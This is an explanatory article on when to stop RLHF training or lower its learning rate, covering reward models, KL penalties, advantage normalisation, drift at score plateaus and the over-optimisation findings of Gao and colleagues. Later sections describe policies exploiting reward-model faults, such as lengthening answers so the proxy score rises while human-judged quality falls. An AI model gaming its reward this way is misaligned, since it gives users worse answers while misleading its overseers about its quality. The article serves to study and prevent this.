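# When to stop RLHF training or lower its learning rate

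## What RLHF training does and why it has no natural end

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone.

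Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces modern RLHF to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the three-stage recipe that became standard after ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers. They then train a reward model on people's comparisons (OpenAI used 33,000 prompts) and finally run reinforcement learning against it (another 31,000 prompts). The first two stages end once they have worked through a fixed dataset, but the reinforcement learning can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing.

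RLHF is no longer the only widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer is right or the tests pass, as the method of choice for reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends these rewards wherever a task allows, because learned reward models are easier to exploit during training, but it leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned reward models. Some recipes use both. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, finished training on a mixture of checkable reasoning problems and general prompts scored by reward models.

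### One cycle of training

The policy is the language model being trained. It starts as a copy of the model from the first stage. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen so that engineers can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

Each cycle begins with the policy generating an answer to each prompt in a batch. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore yield a good answer one time and a poor one the next, and training uses this difference in quality.

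The reward model takes in the prompt and the finished answer and returns one number for the whole answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. But the update has to raise or lower the probability of single tokens. It does so using the advantage, which is how much better an answer, or a token in it, did than expected. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with early RLHF, the expectation comes from a value model, another network that learns during the run to predict the reward still to come at each token. If the value model predicted 1.5 and the answer scored 2, the advantage is 0.5. If the prediction had been 2.5, the same answer would have an advantage of −0.5. PPO has to hold four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value), so every extra cycle needs a lot of memory (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for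 LLM Post-Training*).

The update then changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each token the algorithm computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more probable, and multiplies this direction by the advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. The average of these products over the batch is the gradient, and the step is

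new parameters = old parameters + α × gradient

where α is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient. Its values are tiny. After a grid search, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) settled on 0.000001 for training all the parameters, as the best compromise between raising the reward and keeping the run stable.

PPO limits how far a single batch can move the policy. It commonly takes between one and four steps on a batch before moving on to fresh answers, and it tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. If the permitted range is 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. This does not limit the run as a whole, because the ratio starts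 again at 1 with each new batch, and hundreds of small permitted moves can add up to a large one.

The cycle then repeats with new prompts, which the updated policy answers. At intervals, the engineers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint.

### What a score means

The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a record of which answer people preferred. For two answers A and B with scores r_A and r_B, the model's prediction is

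P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to people's actual choice. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence on it.

The scores have meaning only through this formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a lead of 2 predicts 88%, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. Adding a different constant for each prompt would not change them either, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Scores therefore can't be compared across prompts, and a poem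 with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who trained models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic, accordingly call the scores "not directly meaningful" taken singly. The same goes for the training score, the average that the policy's answers get from the reward model. Its level tells an engineer nothing. A rise from 1 to 2 on the same prompts does carry information: it predicts that people would prefer the later answers roughly 73% of the time. (Only roughly, because the leads vary from prompt to prompt and the formula is not linear.)

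Bai and colleagues checked the reward model's predicted preference rates against people's choices on held-out comparisons. When the model was trained only on helpfulness data, its predictions matched those choices very closely. When harmlessness data was mixed in, it was slightly under-confident. So when one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people prefer it about as often as the model predicts, at least for answers like those in the comparisons. But the model picked the better answer less often when both answers scored high. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy's answers reach that range.

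### The charge for drift

Developers want higher scores, but they also want to keep what the model could do before. Most RLHF set-ups therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model. Bai and colleagues used

total reward = r − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r is the reward model's score and the second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one lets the policy write answers, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and averages. Two identical models have a KL distance of zero. An answer that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model adds 0.69 to the sum behind that average, in units called nats. Strictly speaking this is no distance, since swapping the two models changes the result, but the name has stuck.

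The coefficient λ determines how much the KL penalty affects training, and the effect can be very small. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and their KL distance typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in reward moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52%. They suspected that they could have done without the penalty. In other runs, the penalty has a visible effect. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that the KL distance usually fell in the second half of training, when the policy had already gained its reward and the penalty pulled it back towards the reference model.

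### Why the run does not end by itself

Many reinforcement learning problems have a known maximum score, so one can tell when training is done. A controller that balances a pole on a cart gets a point for every step the pole stays up, so an episode of fixed length has a known maximum. A mathematics problem with a checkable answer typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. RLHF has no known maximum score. The reward model's output layer can return any number, and its zero point is arbitrary, so a training score of 4 may be close to the highest score the reward model would ever give or far below it.

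In theory, the KL penalty gives training an end point. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the total reward, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. But the rescaling needs a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice, so engineers can't use the formula to work out how far training still has to go. With a weak penalty, the end point is also a bad policy. At λ = 0.001, a lead of one point multiplies an answer's odds by e to the power of 1,000, so the optimal policy would give practically all its probability to whichever answer the reward model scores highest, whether or not that answer is sensible.

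The data do not run out either. In supervised learning, the examples are fixed before training starts, so passes over them can be counted. In RLHF, the policy generates the answers it trains on, and every update changes what it will generate next. Prompts are also easy to get. Bai and colleagues added 369,000 prompts generated by a language model to the 137,000 they already had. Updates don't stop when answers improve, because the advantage compares an answer's reward with the expected reward, which rises as the answers get better. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a fixed spread (advantage normalisation).

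So a person has to set the length of the run. *A Long Way to Go* sets it separately for each dataset, generally at 150 to 200 steps, depending on how fast the run converged. Runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further gain in reward or simulated preference. In Lambert's outline of the standard recipe, the stage ends once performance has saturated. That seems a fair description of practice, but it doesn't specify which measure of performance to use.

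### How supervised learning handles the same problem

Training for too long is an old problem in machine learning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes over-training as training that continues after the model has learned the signal and starts fitting noise. Supervised learning has a well-tried remedy called early stopping, which sets aside some examples as a validation set that the model never trains on. The model's performance on this set is measured after each pass over the training data. According to *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022), training usually stops when that performance gets worse or has failed to improve for several rounds. A small validation set gives a noisy estimate of performance, while a large one leaves fewer examples for training.

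Early stopping works because the validation set comes from the same task and has correct labels. If a model is learning to sort photographs, its accuracy on photographs outside the training data is very nearly what one wants to know.

One can apply the same procedure to RLHF by holding out some prompts, having the policy answer them and scoring the answers with the reward model. This would catch a policy that does well only on its training prompts, but not a fault in the reward model, because the same faulty model would score both sets of answers. The goal is true quality, meaning how good people find the answers, and the score is only a proxy for it. Lambert distinguishes over-fitting, where results on the training data and on fresh data diverge under the same measure, from over-optimisation, where the policy does improve on the measure but the measure diverges from the goal.

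The direct check is to have people compare answers from successive checkpoints. Bai and colleagues did this for some of their runs and describe it as slow and expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other only to check it. This comes closer to a validation set, though they warn that the two reward models may share weaknesses.

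### The three choices

Whoever runs the training therefore has to act on imperfect signs, and the simplest action is to stop. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), Kutalev and Markoff ran PPO on a language model while tracking benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and treated a decline in any of them as the signal to stop training.

The engineer can also lower the learning rate. The policy keeps learning from new answers, but each batch changes it less, which leaves more time to notice problems.

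The remaining option is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and either keep it as the final model or resume training from it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the experimenters saved the policy after every iteration. When a run collapsed, they resumed from three iterations before the failure with a freshly initialised value model. An engineer can also lower the learning rate when resuming, which combines this option with the second.

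## Why training goes on changing the model after the score levels off

In many optimisation problems, the gradient shrinks near the solution, so the steps get shorter and the parameters settle on their own. In RLHF runs, the training score often reaches a plateau, where it no longer rises beyond its noise, but the policy's parameters keep moving about as fast as they did while the policy was improving. Kutalev and Markoff encountered this problem at the Moscow company SaluteDevices and drew from it a short rule for when to stop training or lower the learning rate.

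### The study behind the rule

*Investigating on RLHF methodology* covers PPO training of language models with 7 billion and 29 billion parameters. Kutalev and Markoff first had trouble keeping runs stable. The average and range of the reward model's scores fluctuated a good deal, which made the updates unstable. They began with a remedy from earlier work on PPO, which subtracts a moving average from the scores and divides the result by a moving standard deviation, but runs still often diverged suddenly.

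They got much better results by rescaling the advantages separately in each batch instead, as the open-source libraries TRL and trlX do. The length of the gradient (its norm) then stayed roughly constant throughout the run, and they found settings that kept training stable for a long time.

Because its norm is constant, the gradient stays as large as before when the score's growth slows or stops, even though little is left to learn. Its direction becomes "chaotic", in their word, and the model gradually deteriorates. The engineer therefore has to stop the run or lower the learning rate after the average score has risen significantly but while the model is still intact.

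Kutalev and Markoff don't say how large a rise counts as significant. They don't define an intact model either, so readers must infer the meaning from their practice of stopping when any benchmark fell. The final model's results on those benchmarks held steady or fell insignificantly. But they show no runs that ignored the rule or lowered the learning rate instead of stopping, and they give no measurements of the gradient. The explanation therefore rests on their experience and on the algebra of the update.

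Following the rule did not make the model better at everything either. In a side-by-side comparison, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting point on some types of task and lost to it on others, although the reward model scored its answers much higher. Kutalev and Markoff suspect that the cause was the reward model, which had learned from answers that the policy had not written. They checked it on pairs of answers by the starting model. Where human assessors preferred the shorter answer, the reward model agreed with them less than half the time on seven of ten task types, and only 34% of the time on summaries. Training on such scores can make a policy worse at summarising even if every gradient is orderly. The losses in the comparison are therefore weak evidence that training at the plateau damaged the model.

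### What normalisation does to small differences

Advantage normalisation replaces each advantage in a batch by

normalised advantage = (advantage − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for rescaling advantages, which is to keep very large ones from making the update too aggressive and very small ones from making it vanish.

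Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the advantages. If four answers have advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −2, their standard deviation is 1.58 and the normalised values are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the advantages later in the run are 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, the normalised values are the same, so an update that should have been a hundred times weaker has the same strength.

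This would do little harm if the small differences were real. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, split each reward into the true worth of the answer and an error:

reward = signal + noise

If the signal and the noise are independent, their variances add. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.04 throughout the run. Early on, the policy's answers differ a lot in quality, and the signal has a variance of 1. At the plateau, most answers are about equally good, and the signal's variance has fallen to 0.01.

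| | Early in the run | At the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the signal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the noise | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| Signal's share of the variance | 96% | 20% |
| Typical size of the noise without normalisation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Typical size of the noise after normalisation | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The signal's share of the variance falls from 96% to 20% with or without normalisation, because dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number changes their size but not the proportions of signal and error. Without normalisation, a typical advantage would shrink from 1.02 to 0.22, and the updates would weaken as the signal ran out. With it, the updates keep their strength even when error makes up 80% of the variance behind them.

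The error comes partly from the reward model, which may score one phrasing slightly above another for no good reason, and partly from the value model, whose predictions are never exact. (Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer instead push the policy steadily in a wrong direction while the score keeps rising.) No signal is left at the theoretical end point of training with a KL penalty, where every answer has the same total reward after the penalty is subtracted. All true advantages are then zero, and normalisation scales up any remaining errors to the standard size.

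The leftover differences can cause trouble even when they aren't random. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), longer correct answers received slightly lower rewards, and a weight α set the strength of this length penalty. Suppose that all sampled answers to a problem are correct and that their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has a normalised advantage of √3, or about 1.73. Because α cancels out, a penalty weight of 0.001 gives the same normalised advantages as one of 0.5. When the experiments used normalisation, answers rapidly became shorter and accuracy fell.

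### From noisy batches to a random walk

At a plateau, the gradient averaged over all the batches that the policy might generate is close to zero. But each update uses a single batch with a limited number of answers, so its gradient is that average plus an error that depends on which answers were sampled. For example, if several high-scoring answers in one batch open with a question, the update makes such openings more probable. If those openings score badly in the next batch, the next update makes them less probable again. But the two batches also differ in other ways, so the second update doesn't return the parameters to where they were.

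A policy that takes equal steps in independent random directions follows a random walk. After n steps, its typical distance from the start is √n step lengths. Over 400 steps, a policy that kept one direction would travel 400 step lengths, while a random walk would typically end about 20 from where it started. Random drift is therefore much slower than learning, which fits the gradual decline that Kutalev and Markoff describe, but the drift does not stop on its own.

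Drift can harm the policy because the reward only discourages changes that lower the score on the training prompts. If the prompts contain no arithmetic, an update can make the policy worse at arithmetic without affecting the score, and the reward then provides no signal for repairing the damage. PPO's per-batch limit on policy changes and a weak KL penalty do little to prevent this.

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) noted that normalised advantages don't become small when a policy is nearly optimal. They relied on a falling learning rate to make training converge in *Muesli*, a reinforcement learning method they tested mainly on Atari games. Lowering the rate works because the policy wanders less when each step is smaller.

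Direct observations of the walk in RLHF are harder to find. A case study in *S2T-RLHF* (2026) comes close. It compares ways of dividing an answer's reward among its parts, at a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate chosen in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. With the two methods that divided the reward most finely, the KL distance kept rising while the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. With one of them, the KL distance became highly volatile after about 450 steps. The paper interprets this as noise driving the updates. A coarser division, mainly by sentence, also let the policy drift, but its reward stayed comparatively stable. Because the learning rate was so high, the case shows the effect of noise combined with large steps and is weaker evidence about a well-tuned run that has reached a plateau.

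Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied noise on its own by assigning random rewards to answers to arithmetic problems, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, and trained each on either its own answers or the other's. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, for 500 updates per run.

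Mean accuracy rose in all four combinations, by between 0.6 and 13.7 percentage points. The best single run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain over the 16 runs of that combination was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues also tried replacing the problems with strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, some runs still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

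So a few hundred updates without any useful signal can change a model a great deal, as the random-walk account requires. Under that account, the changes should also do harm, but here they mostly helped, possibly because of the starting point. These checkpoints solved few problems at first and seem to have had skills they weren't using, so their scores had far more room to rise than to fall. The reverse is true of a policy that has just finished improving, but this experiment doesn't show how much it would lose.

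### Whether the steps would shrink without normalisation

On the account so far, one might expect that removing normalisation cures the problem, because small advantages would then give small steps. The optimizer complicates this. Instead of the plain update rule, most RLHF runs use Adam, which computes for each parameter

step = α × m / (√v + ε)

where α is again the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all gradients become ten times smaller, m becomes ten times smaller and so does √v. The step stays the same. For this reason, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers it unnecessary to divide the learning rate by the length of the gradient when Adam is in use. By the same reasoning, a run without advantage normalisation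 may keep wandering at full speed, and the constant gradient norm that Kutalev and Markoff blame may not be what kept their steps long.

The steps would shrink in two situations. The first is when the gradients become small compared with ε. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) plots the size of Adam's updates against the size of the loss for an ε of 0.001. Losses above about 1 all led to updates of roughly the same size, but smaller losses led to smaller updates. With that ε, a gradient of 0.0001 gives about 9% of a full step. With an ε of 0.00000001, a common default, the same gradient gives almost a full step.

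The other is that the gradients shrink faster than Adam's averages can follow. The setting β₂ determines how far back v reaches, and at the usual value of 0.999 it covers roughly the last thousand steps, which is longer than many RLHF runs. If the gradients have their full size for 200 steps and a tenth of it for the next 200, v still consists mostly of the early, large gradients at the end, and the step is about 15% of its former length. With a β₂ of 0.98, the step would be back at 61% of that length by then, and at 90% a hundred steps later. So in a short run with a high β₂, removing normalisation does slow the policy's changes for a while, but in a longer run Adam undoes the effect.

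Adam shortens its steps somewhat when the gradients become noise, with or without normalisation. The average m typically covers about ten recent gradients, which partly cancel if they point in random directions. For independent gradients and the usual setting of β₁ = 0.9, a typical step is 23% as long as it would be if they all pointed the same way. A longer plateau does not shorten the steps any further.

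Adam receives only the summed gradient for a batch, so it can't change how much each prompt contributes. Kutalev and Markoff normalised over the whole batch, but many recent runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A prompt whose answers differ by hundredths of a point then has as much weight in the update as one whose answers differ by whole points.

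### The opposite failure

Dividing by the standard deviation does solve a real problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, analysed what happens when advantages keep their natural size. They proved that, for a single prompt,

length of the expected gradient ≤ C × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where C depends on the length of the answers and on how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. If the rewards for a prompt lie a thousand times closer together, the bound is a hundred times lower. The same bound holds under PPO at the start of each iteration.

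The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a prompt that the policy always answers badly has just as small a gradient as one it always answers well. Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using small models (GPT-2 and T5-base). In three of the datasets, a considerable share of the prompts had almost no spread in reward under the starting model, although their rewards were far from the best possible. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to these prompts. The runs used Adam, but it rescaled the gradient of the batch as a whole, so these prompts still contributed a negligible part of it.

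A narrow spread can therefore mean that the policy has finished learning a prompt or that it is stuck on it. Normalisation within the group treats both cases the same way. It helps when the policy is stuck, provided the small differences are real, but it adds noise when the policy has finished learning the prompt. As a run approaches its plateau, a growing share of the narrow groups will probably come from finished prompts, so normalisation that was sensible at the start can become harmful later even if the settings stay the same.

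### Runs with and without normalisation

Several teams have trained the same model both ways. Most of these experiments use GRPO and report results for whole runs, so they are a more direct test of noise amplification than of damage after the score levels off.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, with GPT-4o as the judge for both. The error ranges of the two Arena-Hard figures overlap slightly, so that gain is less certain than its size suggests. When the team repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured variety, three of the four results improved by 3.5 to 6.6 points and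 the fourth fell by 0.9. In mathematics, where a program gave rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference, as their model of signal and noise predicts for rewards without error.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing when the difference arises. Its reward combines a language model's judgements, based partly on a checklist for each prompt, with programmed checks of explicit requirements. The paper compares normal GRPO advantages with a version that subtracts the group mean and multiplies the result by a fixed factor of 6. In that version, three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get advantages of −3, 0 and 3, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give −0.3, 0 and 0.3. GRPO's usual normalisation would give both groups −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

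The two runs looked alike at first. Later, the run without normalisation improved faster, both in training reward and on a separate instruction-following test, and reached a higher peak. This timing is what one would expect if the trouble starts when answers become similar, but it was a single diagnostic comparison, and the reward was not a model trained on human preferences. Shorter steps probably do not explain the gain. Weng and colleagues report a β₂ of 0.98 and about 800 steps for their main experiments, and with such settings Adam would have restored most of the step length. More probably, the run did better because near-ties had less weight in each batch.

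By contrast, *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalisation within each group, normalisation within each minibatch and no normalisation, either in test results or in how the length of the answers grew. The comparison used problems with checkable answers, and Mistral kept the minibatch version.

This doesn't contradict the results with learned rewards, because rewards of 0 or 1 can't be nearly equal without being identical. In a group of 16 answers, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.24, when one answer's reward differs from the rest, and the largest is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most. With a learned reward model, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small, so the factor has no limit. Magistral also removed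 all groups in which every answer had the same reward.

Checkable rewards can also have this problem. In *Part I*, a comparison of common training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards over batches of 1,024 answers. On easy problems, the policy soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation dropped and the gradients became large enough to make training unstable. If 99% of the answers in a batch are right, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the division multiplies every advantage by ten. Training was steadier and more effective without the division. On hard problems, where rewards still varied, the division made little difference.

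The result on easy problems is the most relevant one here, because a policy that has almost mastered its training problems is effectively at a plateau. It also suggests that dividing by the standard deviation can still matter in practice, despite Adam's rescaling. When the divisor is the same for the whole batch, Adam should eventually compensate for its absence, but it may not do so within a few hundred steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) likewise found that dividing by the standard deviation generally lowered final performance on number puzzles with checkable answers.

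By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that normalising rewards made RLHF more stable. Outliers in its learned reward model's scores had disturbed training, so the team normalised the rewards within each group and confined them to the range from −1 to 1. Such measures helped stabilise training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without them, and omitting them gave comparable and sometimes slightly better results.

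Li and colleagues describe a different kind of noise, which is why their finding looks like the reverse of this one, where the noisier reward benefits. If one answer in a group has an absurdly high score, the standard deviation is large, and dividing by it reduces the damage. The division magnifies errors when all the answers score nearly the same, because the standard deviation is then small. A run with a weak reward model may well have both problems, with outliers a danger from the start and near-ties more common towards the end.

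Dropping the division also has a drawback, because the advantages then grow and shrink with the scale of the reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that a change of scale can therefore destabilise training or slow it down. As a compromise, the paper divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of normalising while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model that had learned from about 700,000 human preferences. With GRPO's normalisation for each prompt, the training reward and the KL distance both rose quickly. With normalisation over the batch, the KL distance stayed much smaller. The two models scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a chat benchmark, so the additional drift brought no measurable benefit. The runs also differed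 in the number of answers sampled per prompt, which was four for GRPO and one for the alternative.

Batch-level normalisation, which Kutalev and Markoff also used, gives little weight to prompts whose answers now get similar scores, as long as good and bad answers to other prompts in the batch still score differently. Once the spread of scores has narrowed on nearly all the prompts, the divisor becomes small for the whole batch, which scales the noise back up to full strength.

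## Why a rising score can hide falling quality

In over-optimisation, updates consistently push the policy in the wrong direction, whereas at a plateau they do harm because they have no consistent direction. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, batch after batch pushes the policy towards longer answers, and the training score rises while people like the answers less. Larger batches would average out the noise at a plateau, but here they would only make the policy exploit the reward model's fault more efficiently.

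### The curve that people judged

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues published an early measurement of this effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used PPO to train a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, all with the same reward model. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far away. Paid labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

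A little optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labellers. With more optimisation, their approval fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences, so a higher score tended to go with a worse summary. Each point on this curve is a separate policy, so the curve shows the effect of weakening the penalty, not the progress of a single run. Each point also required new human judgements, which makes such curves expensive.

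### A reward model in place of people

To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone, as in a real run, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

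Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty unless the penalty was itself under study. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The following formula fitted the gold score in the PPO runs well:

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score since the start, in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy. The constant α is the gain at a KL distance of 1 nat, where ln d is zero. The constant β sets how quickly the returns diminish and turn negative.

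Without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. One would expect this of a policy that keeps moving in the same direction. (In a random walk, the KL distance itself would grow in proportion to the steps, and d much more slowly.)

A single value of α fitted all the proxy reward models, while β fell smoothly with the logarithm of their size. Size therefore made little difference early in a run but a great deal later, when the gold score rose for longer and reached a higher peak with larger models. An engineer can't tell how good a reward model is from the first part of a run alone.

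More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

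The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covered only two policy sizes. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance.

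Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score followed a slightly different formula, d × (α − βd). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000, which makes overfitting less likely. PPO needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to make the same progress, but its gold score peaked higher.

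### Why the gold score turns down

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Then for each point of proxy score, the expected gold score rises by

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. A one-point rise in the proxy score then brings an average rise of 0.8 in the gold score. Under these assumptions, the policy improves less than its training score suggests, but more optimisation never makes it worse. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was not normally distributed or another kind of error contributed.

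They mainly suspect errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model can't have learned when an answer becomes too long. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past that point.

A reward model can have good average accuracy and still have a specific fault, such as a bias against shorter answers. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A policy can easily lengthen its answers, so training will probably exploit this weakness.

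Some errors in a proxy score do not lower the quality of the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. An error becomes dangerous when it favours answers that the policy can learn to produce more often.

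### The peak and the cost of missing it

The formula for PPO shows how much an engineer loses by stopping too early or too late. The slope of R(d) is α − β − β ln d. It reaches zero, and the gold score peaks, at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β ln d* equals β, so the gain at the peak is βd*. If the run stops at x times d* instead, the gain is

R(xd*) = xd* × (α − β ln d* − β ln x) = βd* × x(1 − ln x)

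The share of the peak gain that the policy keeps is therefore x(1 − ln x), whatever the values of α and β.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, then d* is exp(1.5), or 4.48. That corresponds to a KL distance of about 20 nats, and the peak gain is 1.79 standard deviations.

| Stopping point, as a multiple of d* | KL distance relative to the peak | KL distance in nats | Share of the peak gain kept |
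|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 13 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 29 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 45 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 148 | 0% |

Because d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, the first column also roughly indicates timing. If the gold score peaks at step 200, stopping anywhere between steps 160 and 240 loses at most about 2% of the gain. Stopping at step 100 keeps 85%, and stopping at step 300 keeps 89%. By about step 544, the policy is back at the gold score it started with, and after that it is worse than before training. The training score doesn't show this decline, because the proxy scores kept rising past the peak and eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

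In the table, a small overshoot loses slightly less gold score than an equally large undershoot. But the table leaves out the computing time that the extra steps take. Those steps also move the policy further from the reference model, which puts the policy's other skills at risk.

Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails near the start of training, where it gives the curve an infinite slope. A real curve has to rise less steeply at first. The formula may therefore overstate the quality reached by stopping very early, and even the 85% figure for stopping at half of d* is uncertain.

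A bigger problem is that nobody knows α and β during a real run. Estimating them requires gold scores, which in practice means human judgements, preferably including some from beyond the peak. The position of the peak is also extremely sensitive to both constants. With α still at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 106.

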